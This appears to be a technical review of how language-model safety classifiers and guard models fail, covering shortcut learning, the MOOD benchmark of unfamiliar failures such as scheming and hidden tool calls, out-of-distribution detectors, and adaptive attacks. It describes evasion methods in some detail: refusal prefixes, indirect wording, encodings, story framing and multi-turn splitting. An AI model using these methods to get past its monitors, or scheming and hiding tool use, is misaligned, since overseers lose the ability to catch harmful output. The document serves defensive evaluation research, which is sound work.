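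They then had GPT-4o replace the prompts' harmful content with harmless content while keeping the grammar and length. The probes still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts. When GPT-4o reworded them without changing their meaning, the probes flagged only 0% to 17%, so the original phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. The probes also flagged 40% to 80% of harmless questions that contain alarming words, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer program.

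Wang and colleagues' training data resembled the toy case, with one source for each label. Their probes detected at most 31% of HarmBench when it was not in the training data, and some detected almost none of it. Fomin's 42.8% came from a probe trained on sixteen datasets. More varied training data may have helped, but the two studies differ in too many other ways to be sure.

### Guard models and prompted judges on the same prompts

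Fomin also ran existing guards on his datasets. The table compares Meta's Llama Guard 3 and its smaller Prompt Guard 2 with the Llama-3.1-8B probe. He tested the probe only on datasets left out of its training and set its threshold to match each guard's false positive rate on harmless data.

| Share detected | Llama Guard 3 | Probe, same 3.0% false positive rate | Prompt Guard 2 | Probe, same 0.4% false positive rate |
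|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests | 97.4% | 63.9% | 36.7% | 45.8% |
| Jailbreaks | 28.9% | 55.6% | 48.5% | 20.4% |
| Injections hidden in other material | 27.4% | 60.4% | 37.3% | 20.5% |
| Password extraction | 15.2% | 54.1% | 100.0% | 11.5% |

Meta built Llama Guard to detect harmful conversations, so its low scores on injections and password attacks partly reflect a different task, not just unfamiliar data. Probes beat Llama Guard on hidden injections at equal false positive rates, but at a rate of 0.4%, Prompt Guard 2 detected nearly twice as many as the probe did. This contradicts the claim in the paper's introduction that probes beat both guards. Neither guard can read the tool descriptions that AI agents receive, so Fomin couldn't test the guards on attacks that depend on those descriptions.

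Two other products, made specifically to detect injections, failed in opposite ways. ProtectAI's detector flagged 4.2% of the harmless prompts but found only 8% of the hidden injections. Deepset's found more than 99.9% of the injections but also flagged 82.4% of the harmless prompts, so its high recall is weak evidence that it can tell the two apart.

A general model can act as a judge without training on labelled attacks, but its results depend on the wording of its instructions. Fomin tested Llama-3.1-8B on the same 10,054 prompts with four versions of the instructions.

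| Instructions | Hidden injections detected | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Basic request for a verdict | 11.0% | 1.4% |
| Mention hidden injections by name | 23.5% | 0.5% |
| Include three worked examples | 46.0% | 3.5% |
| Assign the role of security analyst | 93.0% | 18.9% |

Naming the attack in the instructions roughly doubled detection and also reduced false alarms, so a shifted threshold alone can't explain the difference between versions. The security analyst version flagged 91.1% of the harmless emails in BIPIA, which makes it useless for an email assistant. A fifth version asked the model to reason first, and on the adversarial prompts it never produced a verdict that the software could read. Larger models may be less sensitive to wording, but a published score for a prompted judge applies only to the instructions it was measured with.

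### Shortcuts in output classifiers

Fomin tested only prompts. In *When Refusal Looks Safe*, Feng, Zang and colleagues (2026) found a comparable problem in guards that judge responses. In WildGuardMix, a widely used training dataset, all 10,651 refusals of harmful prompts are labeled "unharmful". In another dataset, GR-Train, 114 of 19,750 refusals (0.6%) are labeled "harmful". This is probably because developers get safe examples from models that refuse and harmful examples from models that don't. A guard trained on such data can learn that the wording of a refusal means a response is safe, even when harmful content follows.

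To test this, Feng and colleagues added a short refusal to the start of harmful responses without changing anything else. For WildGuard, which was built with WildGuardMix, at least one of three refusals changed the verdict from harmful to harmless for 37.7% of 282 harmful responses. Three unrelated sentences did so for only 0.7%. WildGuard had originally caught only 67.4% of the responses, so the refusals undid more than half of its correct detections.

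Two guards trained on GR-Train changed their verdicts on 21.7% and 16.0% of the responses, compared with about 5% for unrelated sentences. Two guards trained on data from Aegis2, which has more varied safe responses, changed about 5% of their verdicts for both kinds of sentence. This fits the idea that the training data creates the shortcut, but the guards differ in other ways too. Llama Guard 3 and Qwen's guard also had the problem, and their training data is not public. In the three families that had guards of two sizes, the smaller guard was usually more vulnerable.

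Feng and colleagues then looked for the parts of each guard responsible for these mistakes. Using 300 examples, they identified between 0.7% and 8.6% of the guard's internal components and switched them off. Across seven guards, the average failure rate dropped from 16.4% to 3.4%. The rate also dropped when the refusal appeared in the middle or at the end of the response, which the 300 examples did not cover. Some of the improvement may come from the guards becoming more likely to flag any text. On unmodified responses, average recall rose from 71.6% to 76.7% while F1 barely changed, which suggests that precision fell.

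This is stronger causal evidence than Fomin's removal of 14 features, but it is narrower. It shows that particular components cause failures on text containing one known cue, but not how much of a guard's loss on a new dataset comes from that cue or from all such cues together.

Writing style can have a similar effect. In an experiment in *Know Thy Judge* (2025), a language model rewrote responses as stories, with almost no effect on human judgments of harm. The miss rate rose by 24 percentage points for the classifier released with HarmBench, 20 for Google's ShieldGemma and 12 for WildGuard. For Llama Guard, the story style instead raised the false positive rate by 6 points. Turning the responses into bullet points made all four slightly more accurate. A developer who validates a classifier on one style therefore can't assume its miss rate will hold for another.

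In a larger test, *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four output classifiers, including Llama Guard 3, with 6,642 human labels on responses from four language models under five kinds of attack. On average, the classifiers did only slightly better than chance. However, the human labellers saw only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This removed most of the obvious refusals, which are easy to classify correctly, so the classifiers would probably be more accurate across all responses.

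## Failures absent from the training data

A shortcut can make a classifier miss familiar kinds of harm when they come from a new source. Other harmful text is of a kind that the training data did not include at all. It is hard to measure how a released classifier handles such text, because its training data is usually vast, undisclosed or both. If the classifier catches a supposedly new kind of attack, it may have trained on thousands of similar examples.

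MOOD (Misalignment Out Of Distribution), a benchmark from May 2026, avoids this problem by supplying training data as well as tests. Its developers trained their own guards on a restricted set of safe and unsafe conversations, then tested them on seven kinds of failure that they had kept out of that set. Each guard is a language model that reads a whole conversation and uses an added layer to give it one score. The training prompts come from Anthropic's human-preference data, as did Llama Guard's.

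The main results are for a guard built on Google's Gemma 2 9B, with its threshold set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. According to the *MOOD Bench Leaderboard*, the guard caught 90.8% of familiar unsafe conversations. For the kinds of unsafe conversation withheld from training, the share it caught ranged from 82.7% to zero.

| Withheld failure | What the assistant does | Recall |
|---|---|---|
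| Controlling | Subtly steers the user into self-damaging behaviour | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | Flatters the user far beyond encouragement | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks | Answers a harmful request that the user has disguised | 46.3% |
| Scheming | Writes notes about a hidden harmful goal, then gives an innocent-looking reply | 37.1% |
| Hidden tool calls | Uses a software tool for something the user didn't ask for and doesn't mention it | 2.8% |
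| Missing tools | Pretends to do a task that its tools can't do | 0.6% |
| Insecure code | Writes code with a security flaw | 0.0% |

At this threshold, a guard that flagged conversations at random would catch 1% of every set. The Gemma guard caught less than 1% of the missing-tools and insecure-code sets, so it was less likely to flag these failures than an ordinary harmless conversation.

The leaderboard gives this guard an overall score of 38.8%. It describes that score as an average over the withheld kinds, but its figures match only an average that also includes the familiar unsafe conversations. Recall on the seven withheld sets alone averages 31.3%.

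### Whether the test sets are new

Leakage can also distort benchmarks of unfamiliar inputs. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark whose supposedly unfamiliar set contained a class from the model's training data. Correcting the mistake raised the AUC from 0.326 to 0.911.

To look for such overlap, MOOD's developers had a language model check conversations for the property that defines each test set. At least 92.8% of the conversations in each test set had its property. For six of the seven failures, at most 2.9% of the guard's training data had the property, while for the seventh, controlling, 7.8% did. The developers attribute most of the matches in the training data to mistakes by the checking model. Still, controlling has by far the highest recall, perhaps partly because it is the least new.

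The failures were absent from the guard's safety training data, but Gemma had already been trained on a huge amount of general text, which may well have included discussions of jailbreaks and insecure code.

Unfamiliar text may be only part of the reason for the scores near zero. In the developers' example of a familiar unsafe conversation, the assistant gives a prejudiced answer about intelligence in different countries. Training on such examples does little to teach a guard that a flawed database query is unsafe, and a human moderator trained on the same examples might also approve the query. For insecure code, MOOD therefore partly tests whether a guard can infer a rule that was missing from its training.

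### Perplexity and Mahalanobis distance

An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector might help when a guard can't recognise a new kind of harm. It scores how much a text differs from the training data, without judging whether the text is harmful. Of the several methods tested in MOOD, the two that worked best were fitted only to the safe training conversations.

**Perplexity** measures how poorly a language model predicts a text. The developers fine-tuned a model to predict the safe conversations token by token. For a new conversation of T tokens, the model gives each token x_t a probability based on the tokens before it, and

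perplexity = exp(−(1/T) × Σ log p(x_t | x_1, …, x_(t−1))).

The perplexity is 2 if every token has a probability of 1/2, and 4 if every token has a probability of 1/4. A few improbable tokens make little difference in a long text. For example, if 195 tokens in a 200-token conversation have a probability of 1/2 and the other five have a probability of 1/1,000, the perplexity is 2.3.

**Mahalanobis distance** measures how far a text's activations are from those of the safe conversations. The developers ran each safe training conversation through the guard and recorded its activations at the last token, a list of numbers z. They calculated the average list μ and the covariance matrix Σ, which describes how much each activation varies and how the activations vary together. The squared distance of a new conversation is

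D²(z) = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).

Suppose there are two activations, which vary independently across safe conversations with standard deviations of 1 and 10. A conversation that differs from the average by 5 has a squared distance of 25 if the difference is in the first activation, but only 0.25 if it is in the second. The same difference therefore adds more to the distance when it is in an activation that varies less across safe conversations.

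The method fits one Gaussian to the safe conversations. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) notes that D² is then equivalent to the negative log-likelihood, up to a constant and a scaling factor. If the activations form several clusters, as *Rainproof* (2022) found in translation models, a text halfway between two clusters can get a low score while resembling neither. *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* (Podolskiy, Lipin and colleagues, 2021) avoids this by using the distance to the nearest class centre, but that requires class labels.

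In earlier comparisons, neither perplexity nor Mahalanobis distance was consistently better. Ren and colleagues took a model that summarises BBC articles and tested it on articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. Perplexity identified the unfamiliar articles with an AUC of 0.424, which is worse than guessing, while the Mahalanobis distance of the summaries reached 0.944. *AP-OOD* (2026) reports a test with a small general language model in which perplexity had the higher average AUC, 0.776 to 0.678, although Mahalanobis distance was better on one of the five datasets.

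Which detection method works better also depends on how the text is unfamiliar. *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares perplexity with a classifier's confidence in its own answer. Perplexity was the better detector in 11 of 12 tests where the domain or style of the text changed, but the worse one in both tests where the text belonged to new classes. Harmful content written in an ordinary style may therefore have normal perplexity.

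### Combining the detectors with the guard

MOOD's developers added each detector's score to the guard's:

S_combined = S_guard + λ × S_OOD.

They chose the largest weight λ that did not lower recall on familiar unsafe conversations at a 1% false positive rate. They did not use the withheld failures to choose λ, since that would have made the test easier. To combine the two detectors, they put the scores on a common scale and averaged them.

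| Recall, Gemma 2 9B | Guard alone | With perplexity | With Mahalanobis | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 88.1% | 87.8% | 89.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.6% | 53.8% | 59.9% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 61.1% | 64.7% | 70.0% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 45.7% | 47.7% | 51.4% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 0.1% | 8.5% | 2.2% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 0.1% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
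| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 36.3% | 38.1% | 39.2% |

Using both detectors raised the average by about eight points, but nearly all of the gain was on failures that the guard already caught fairly often. It is unclear whether two detectors are better than one. On the leaderboard, adding only Mahalanobis distance to the guard gives 17.4% recall on missing tools, not 2.7%, and ranks slightly ahead of adding both detectors.

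The gain also depends on the threshold. With the familiar set included in the average, both detectors together added six or seven points at a 1% false positive rate but only about two at 0.5%. MOOD has no results for a threshold as strict as Anthropic's 0.1%.

Perplexity helps when unusual wording runs through the whole conversation. Extreme flattery, for example, makes many tokens surprising, which raises the average. But an assistant that calls the wrong tool may produce only a few odd tokens in a long exchange, too few to raise the average noticeably.

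To explain the Mahalanobis results, the developers plotted the activations of a guard built on Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. Familiar conversations lay mostly along one line from safe to unsafe. Flattering and controlling replies also lay along this line, while insecure code and the tool failures were far from it. The developers conclude that the detector helps most with failures far from the line, but they measured improvement relative to the guard's original recall. By that measure, the rise in recall on insecure code from 0% to 3.2% is an infinite improvement. Recall on jailbreaks rose from 32.0% to 54.2%, a much larger gain in percentage points.

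The weighted sum may explain why a large distance is often not enough to get an output flagged, since the more confident the guard is that the output is harmless, the larger the distance must be. Suppose λ is 0.1, the threshold is 3, and the guard gives a familiar harmless conversation a raw score of −6. With a distance of 60, its total is 0. A jailbreak with a guard score of −1 and a distance of 80 has a total of 7, so the monitor flags it. Insecure code at the same distance but with a guard score of −8 has a total of 0 and passes. It would need a distance of more than 110 to be flagged.

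A classifier's own activations can also be unreliable for detecting unfamiliar inputs. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue that training gives a classifier no incentive to learn features that don't help with its task. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. Mahalanobis distance separated the dogs from the familiar images with an AUC of only 0.537, because the training had not required the classifier to tell dogs from cats.

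Li and colleagues also trained a detector on examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, which an operator facing a new failure could not do. Even this detector could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images in the harder sets, so the activations must have lacked some of the necessary information. Where the information was present, using only the most relevant directions improved Mahalanobis-distance detection by more than ten points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset were poor for others, so an operator could not choose them in advance.

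Fine-tuning can nevertheless make Mahalanobis distance more useful. Podolskiy and colleagues found that it packs familiar requests into tight clusters, which makes many unfamiliar ones stand out. In MOOD, the distance raised average recall on the withheld sets to 38.1% when computed from the guard's activations, but only to 32.1% when computed from those of the original Gemma model. The method works when new text happens to differ in ways the guard has learned to represent.

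### False alarms on harmless novelty

An OOD detector cannot tell a new kind of harm from a new kind of harmless text. To measure the resulting false alarms, MOOD tested the monitors on safe conversations in Swahili, a language almost absent from the training set. It kept the thresholds that flagged 1% of familiar safe conversations.

The guard alone flagged none of the Swahili conversations. It flagged 10.9% with perplexity added, 98.4% with Mahalanobis distance added instead, and 97.8% with both. If Swahili made up 1% of otherwise familiar harmless traffic, adding Mahalanobis distance would raise the overall false positive rate from 1% to about 2%.

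The developers then added 20 harmless Swahili conversations to the data for the Mahalanobis detector. False alarms on Swahili fell to 7.6%, and average recall on the withheld failures stayed the same. So few examples can reduce false alarms because the formula divides squared distance by variance. Suppose 10,000 training conversations have a variance of 1 in some direction, and Swahili text lies 50 units from their average. Its squared distance is 2,500. Adding 20 conversations at that point raises the variance to about 6, and the squared distance of the next Swahili conversation falls to about 420.

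The fix requires someone to find each new kind of harmless text and confirm that it is harmless. The fix might also make harmful text in the same language look familiar, which MOOD does not test because it contains no harmful Swahili. The guard's perfect score on harmless Swahili is also not evidence that it can interpret the language, because a guard that passed everything in Swahili would score just as well.

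Asking a model about its own uncertainty caused fewer false alarms. The developers gave an instruction-following version of Gemma a written policy and asked how certain it was that a conversation complied. Adding this score to the guard's own score raised average recall on the withheld sets to 34.0%, while flagging only 1.1% of the Swahili conversations. But with the smallest Qwen model, the same method slightly lowered recall.

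### Ensembles and larger models

Another way to detect unfamiliar text is to train several guards and look for disagreement. MOOD trained five on Gemma 2 9B and used the highest of their scores. Average recall on the withheld sets was 29.5%, slightly below the single guard's 31.3%. A similar ensemble on Qwen2.5-7B reached 25.8%, compared with 24.0% for one guard.

An ensemble can help a great deal if its members make independent mistakes. Suppose each of five guards catches 30% of a new kind of harm and flags 0.2% of harmless text, and the ensemble flags a text if any guard does. If the guards' errors were independent, the ensemble would catch 83% of the harm and flag about 1% of harmless text. If their errors were identical, it would still catch only 30%. The five Gemma guards' scores were highly correlated, which puts them close to the second case. They started from the same language model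 and learned from the same data, so their agreement is weak evidence about whether a text is familiar.

Larger models had higher average recall, but the improvement was small and uneven. For the Qwen guards, average recall on the withheld sets rose from 21.5% with 1.5 billion parameters to 24.0% with 7 billion and 28.5% with 32 billion. But recall on scheming fell from 35.8% with the smallest to 24.8% with the largest. All six guards, three Qwen and three Gemma, caught 0.0% of insecure code and less than 1% of the missing-tool failures.

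Adding both detectors to the smallest Qwen guard raised its recall to 29.9%, slightly higher than the largest guard's recall without them. This comparison uses the same 1% threshold on familiar text, so it does not count the extra false alarms on unfamiliar harmless text.

Larger Gemma guards did not consistently perform better. With both detectors, average recall fell from 39.2% for the 9-billion-parameter guard to 33.3% for the 27-billion-parameter guard. The developers suggest that the largest model was poorly trained because they used the same training settings for every size.

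### Whether more varied training data is enough

MOOD may exaggerate the problem for production classifiers, because no company would deploy a guard trained on such a narrow set. Its developers tested this by adding some of the withheld failures to the training data, and they report that more varied data doesn't reliably fix the problem.

Their all-but-one test works like Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test. The developers trained a guard on the original data plus six of the seven withheld sets, then tested it on the seventh. Because some of the six sets might resemble the seventh, they also trained six guards, each on the original data plus only one of those sets. They counted a failure as caught if any of these six guards flagged it, a measure they call the union. If the all-but-one guard does clearly better than the union, it has learned something from the mixture that the other guards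 did not learn from the separate sets.

| Recall, Gemma 2 9B | Original training data | Union of six guards | All-but-one guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controlling | 82.7% | 90.7% | 88.5% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% | 58.8% | 58.2% |
| Jailbreaks | 46.3% | 68.6% | 61.2% |
| Scheming | 37.1% | 58.4% | 81.6% |
| Hidden tool calls | 2.8% | 23.5% | 40.7% |
| Missing tools | 0.6% | 28.4% | 30.7% |
| Insecure code | 0.0% | 0.4% | 1.9% |
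| Average of the seven | 31.3% | 47.0% | 51.8% |

The mixture clearly helped with scheming and hidden tool calls, but not with most of the other failures. Scheming was the only failure on which it consistently outperformed the union across all six base models. The developers conclude that data diversity helps with some new failures, but that operators should not rely on it alone.

The results also support a more favourable view of diverse training data. The all-but-one guard's average recall was about 20 points higher than the original guard's, while the two OOD detectors added only eight. The comparison with the union of six guards also puts the all-but-one guard at a disadvantage, because each of the six has its own 1% false positive rate. Together they could flag up to 6% of familiar harmless text, while the all-but-one guard flags 1%.

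Much of the gain comes from training on similar test sets. Adding the hidden-tool-call failures to the training data alone raised recall on missing tools from 0.6% to 28.4%. A production guard could benefit in the same way, since a new failure will often resemble one its developer already knows about. None of the other sets closely resembled insecure code, and the best all-but-one guard on any base model caught only 10.2% of it.

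The developers also cite failures in production, including the overly flattering version of GPT-4o that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. They acknowledge that this evidence is anecdotal. It shows that a widely used chatbot can fail in a way its developer did not foresee, but not that a production guard would have missed the failure.

Production guards train on many more kinds of harm, so MOOD's average recall of 31.3% is not an estimate of theirs. The insecure-code result is more relevant to them, because a guard with over 90% recall on familiar harm caught no examples of a kind its training data did not cover. A company could check for such gaps by withholding one kind of harm at a time from its own training data, and could publish the results without releasing the data.

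## Adversarial rewriting and how it differs from accidental shift

Someone who deliberately rewrites harmful content looks for a version that gets past the guard and is still useful to the reader, whereas MOOD's developers did not choose their test conversations for their ability to get past a guard.

### Worst case and average case

Let D be a distribution of harmful texts. For each text x, let U(x) be the set of rewrites that keep its content usable, including x itself. Let m(x′) be the probability that the classifier passes the rewrite x′, which is 0 or 1 if the classifier always gives the same verdict on the same text. The worst-case miss rate is

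E_{x∼D}[max_{x′∈U(x)} m(x′)].

For each harmful text, the formula takes the usable rewrite most likely to pass, then averages over all the texts. Accidental shift involves no such choice. If C(x) is the distribution of changes that happen to x by chance, such as typing errors, the average-case miss rate is

E_{x∼D} E_{x′∼C(x)}[m(x′)].

If accidental changes, like adversarial rewrites, keep the content usable, the classifier's worst-case miss rate is at least as high as its average-case miss rate, and it can be far higher. Suppose each harmful text has 1,000 usable rewrites and the classifier misses only one of them. A random rewrite gets through 0.1% of the time, but an attacker who can find the right one always succeeds.

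In *On Guardrail Models' Robustness to Mutations and Adversarial Attacks*, Bassani and Sanchez (2025) tested 15 guardrail models on 100 plainly unsafe English prompts. One of them, Llama Guard 3 8B, missed 1% of the prompts as written. When they put the prompts into each of 84 jailbreak templates collected from public sources, it missed 10% on average. When they used the most successful template for each prompt, it missed all 100.

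A universal jailbreak is a single technique that defeats a system's safeguards across many different harmful requests. This is a stricter requirement than having some technique that works for each request. If ten techniques each work on a different tenth of requests, an attacker who can switch between them always succeeds, even though no single technique works on more than 10% of requests.

A classifier can also do well against rewriting and badly on accidental shift. For example, it might flag every usable rewrite of the fraud instructions in its training data but miss insecure code that nobody has disguised.

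Researchers first worked out the worst-case measure for images. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) allows any change within a fixed distance of the original image. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (2019) contrasts that measure with average performance on common kinds of image damage. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019) argues that methods that improve one should also improve the other. But that argument depends on the geometry of small changes to pixels. In text, distance is a poor guide to whether a rewrite keeps its content, since a translation changes every word and preserves the content, while deleting the single word "not" reverses it.

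Email spammers were trying to get past filters long before language-model chatbots existed. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) takes from spam research the distinction between a spammer who wants to get any message through a filter and one who needs to send a particular message. The second has fewer options, as does a chatbot user who needs specific instructions rather than any harmful text. People who post on moderated websites commonly disguise keywords to avoid toxicity filters. In a 2019 paper, Emily Dinan and colleagues used attacks written by people to make a classifier for unsafe dialogue more robust.

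### What a rewrite changes

Rewrites differ in what they change, and each kind makes a different assumption of the classifier false. An attacker can combine them.

| What changes | Assumption that fails |
|---|---|
| Characters | Harmful words arrive in a form that the classifier has seen |
| Wording or language | Harmful text sounds like the harmful training examples |
| Stated purpose | The text contains enough information to decide the label |
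| Distribution across turns, or between input and output | The piece of text that the classifier scores contains all of the harm |

When each keyword in Bassani and Sanchez's unsafe prompts contained one typing error, Llama Guard 3 8B missed 6% to 13% of the prompts, depending on the kind of error. IBM's four Granite Guardian models missed at most 5%, even when each prompt contained the kind of error that worked best against the model. But they flagged 7% to 62% of harmless prompts with typing errors, compared with 1% to 3% of the same prompts without them. They seem to resist this kind of rewriting partly by treating odd spelling as harmful, which works poorly when the errors are accidental.

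*Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (Karne, 2026) compared indirect, direct and blunt wordings of 647 harmful requests. Language models and human annotators checked that all three versions asked for the same thing. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chatbot prompts, Llama Guard 3 flagged 94% of the blunt versions and 15% of the indirect ones. WildGuard's rate fell from 99% to 54%.

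An indirect request could be a milder one, so Karne also examined what Google's Gemma model wrote in reply. Gemma refused 344 of the requests when they were phrased bluntly but answered them when they were phrased more softly. For 86% of these, two automated graders both rated at least one answer harmful when they judged it as a reply to the original request.

Bluntness therefore looks like another shortcut. Karne tested this on Qwen's guard by calculating the average difference between its activations for blunt and indirect requests, then adding that difference to its activations for indirect requests that Gemma answered. The guard had flagged 26% of these requests and now flagged 100%, although the text stayed the same. A difference calculated only from harmless requests had nearly the same effect, so the guard must have been responding largely to tone. Karne did not write the requests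 to defeat any particular guard, and an attacker who searched for wording that passes could probably evade a guard more often.

Translation changes the vocabulary completely. It produces the same covariate shift as a harmless conversation in a rare language, except that the attacker can choose the language the classifier handles worst.

**Stated purpose.** Someone can present harmful instructions as fiction or research without changing the instructions. A policy may allow a text for one purpose and forbid it for another, so the correct label may depend on the sender's real purpose, which the classifier cannot check. Fiction can also mislead a classifier when the policy makes no exception for it, as *Know Thy Judge* showed by rewriting responses as stories.

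An attacker can spread harmful content over several messages or divide it between a question and its answer. Each part may look harmless, so a classifier that scores the parts separately can miss the harm. An exchange classifier addresses the split between question and answer by reading both together. However, reading more text can also introduce errors, since harmless passages in She and colleagues' experiments made guards more likely to judge content "safe".

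### Static and adaptive tests

A static test uses a fixed set of items written without access to the classifier. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees the classifier's responses and uses them to revise the text.

Gilmer and colleagues point out that any procedure that does not depend on the classifier produces a fixed distribution of texts. A developer can sample from that distribution to train the classifier and measure its recall, as with any other covariate shift. An adaptive attacker's texts depend on the classifier, so retraining it changes the deployment distribution q(x). A developer who reweights validation data towards last month's attacks therefore learns little about next month's attacks.

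A classifier can also do well on a static test by memorising it. The Granite Guardian models missed at most 2% of unsafe prompts placed inside a published set of fictional scenes, even with the most successful scene for each prompt. When Bassani and Sanchez reworded the scenes' template but kept its logic, the same models missed 29% to 98%. The researchers suspect that the training data included the original template or something like it.

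In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences, but the adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Four of the 12 were detectors, which classify text as safe or unsafe. An automated search beat three of them in over 90% of cases and the fourth, PIGuard, in 71%.

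These rates do not estimate what an ordinary user could achieve. The search received each detector's confidence score as well as its verdict, and Nasr and colleagues did not tightly limit computing power because they were testing whether a defence could be beaten, not how much effort it would take. The detectors were screening for prompt injections, not harmful outputs. At least one detector, ProtectAI's, may have been weak from the start, since it did poorly even in Fomin's static tests. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful for blocking unsophisticated attacks.

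The choice of test cases can also exaggerate the gap between static and adaptive attack success rates. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences with low static attack success rates had rates of up to 50% under adaptive attack. The researchers measured the static rates on 420 cases but the adaptive rates on only 40 that they had selected as vulnerable, because testing adaptive attacks on all 420 was too expensive.

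With full access to the weights of 15 guards, Bassani and Sanchez searched against each guard for a single extra token that would make an unsafe prompt pass. On average, the guards missed 44.5% of the altered prompts, compared with about 7% of the originals. The miss rate for altered prompts ranged from 8% to 97% across the guards. An attacker without the weights could not run this search directly, and the test covered prompts rather than outputs.

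An adaptive test can still miss rewrites that a better attacker would find. Uesato and colleagues note that an attack's success rate is only a lower bound on the worst case. One defence for image classifiers had 75% accuracy against the attack in its original evaluation but 0% against a stronger one. Human attackers can also find attacks that software misses. On a selected set of Nasr and colleagues' scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants in a public competition collectively succeeded every time.

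### Rewriting an output

An attacker can type anything into a prompt but can change an output only through the model that writes it. To succeed, the attacker has to get the model both to produce the harmful content and to put it in a form that the output classifier passes.

In *Llama Guard 3 Vision*, Chi, Karn and colleagues (2024) measured how much this helps. Their guard, which Meta released for conversations containing images, can judge either the prompt or the response. They attacked it with full access to its weights, using 100 harmful conversations with images and another 100 with only text. The image attack made small changes to pixels, and the text attack added an optimised string of characters.

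| What the guard judged | What the attacker changed | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Image in the prompt, slightly | 21% | 70% |
| Response | Image in the prompt, slightly | 6% | 22% |
| Prompt | Text of the prompt | 4% | 72% |
| Response | Text of the prompt | 16% | 30% |
| Response | Text of the response | 16% | 75% |

The guard was much more robust when it judged responses and the attacker could alter only the prompt. Even unlimited changes to the image raised its miss rate on responses to only 27%. Chi and colleagues conclude that the guard relies mainly on the response and largely ignores the prompt. It loses this robustness when the added text is in the response itself, but an attacker would need to make the model write that exact string after its harmful answer.

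Chi and colleagues describe their results as a reasonable upper bound for practical attacks, because a real attacker would usually know less than the attacker in their tests. That bound applies only to the kinds of attack they tried. They did not test asking the model to write its answer in different words or in another format, an attack that doesn't require an exact string. Uesato and colleagues' argument implies that 30% is a lower bound on what the best possible change to the prompt could achieve.

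A disguised output also has to remain useful, and every transformation gives the model another chance to make a mistake or lose important details. But the reader is usually the person who asked for the disguise, and will accept obvious changes and do some work to recover the content. Gilmer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which someone streams a boxing match illegally and crops the picture to avoid automatic detection. The viewers can see the cropping, but they want to watch the match and don't mind. U(x) therefore contains far more than the subtle rewrites that would fool an unsuspecting reader.

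The model that writes an output is often larger and more capable than the classifier that checks it, so it may be able to write in a form the classifier can't interpret. In Bassani and Sanchez's tests of encoded prompts, there was one encoding under which the original Llama Guard flagged no prompts, safe or unsafe, and the smallest Llama Guard 3 flagged all of them. Neither could tell safe prompts from unsafe ones, so changing the threshold would not have helped. General-purpose language models can often decode such text. A developer could use a larger classifier or refuse all encoded text, but the first costs more and the second blocks legitimate uses.

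### Repeated attempts

If each attempt has a probability p of passing, and attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n attempts passes is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

If a classifier misses each attempt independently with a probability of 1%, an attacker has a 63% chance of getting at least one harmful text through in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. At a miss rate of 0.1%, the attacker needs about 3,000 attempts to reach 95%. A low miss rate therefore protects much less against someone who can keep trying than against accidental shift, where each harmful text arrives once.

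Account bans make repeated attempts harder. Suppose every failed attempt produces a flag, and the operator bans an account after three flags. Each account then gives the attacker about a 3% chance of success, so the attacker needs about 100 accounts instead of one to reach a 95% chance. How much the ban helps depends on how hard it is to open a new account.

A strict ban also affects innocent users. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, someone who sends 1,000 harmless messages will receive one false flag on average. If false flags are independent, the chance of three or more is about 8%. An operator would probably want a person to review the flags before banning anyone. Bans also don't stop an attacker from privately testing rewrites against a downloaded copy of an open guard model before sending anything to the service that uses it.

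Repeated attempts to get past a classifier are rarely independent, because the same text normally gets the same verdict and similar rewrites tend to fail together. Bassani and Sanchez tested Llama Guard 3 8B on prompts with five kinds of typing error. Based on its miss rate for each kind, about 39% of prompts would have passed with at least one kind if the misses were independent. The actual share was 20%.

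Some requests may also be much more likely to get through than others. Suppose half of all requests have a 2% chance of passing on each attempt and the other half have no chance. The average is still 1%, but after 300 attempts at each request, only about half will have passed, not the 95% expected if every request had a 1% chance. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) found a similar pattern in language models' answers to jailbreak prompts. An automated judge scored the harmfulness of ten answers to each prompt. For most prompts the score never changed, but for nearly one in five it ranged from the lowest possible score to the highest.

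An attacker who learns from failed attempts is more likely to succeed. If the chance of success starts at 1% and rises by 0.1 percentage points with each attempt, the attacker has an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 attempts, compared with 39% if the chance per attempt stays at 1%.

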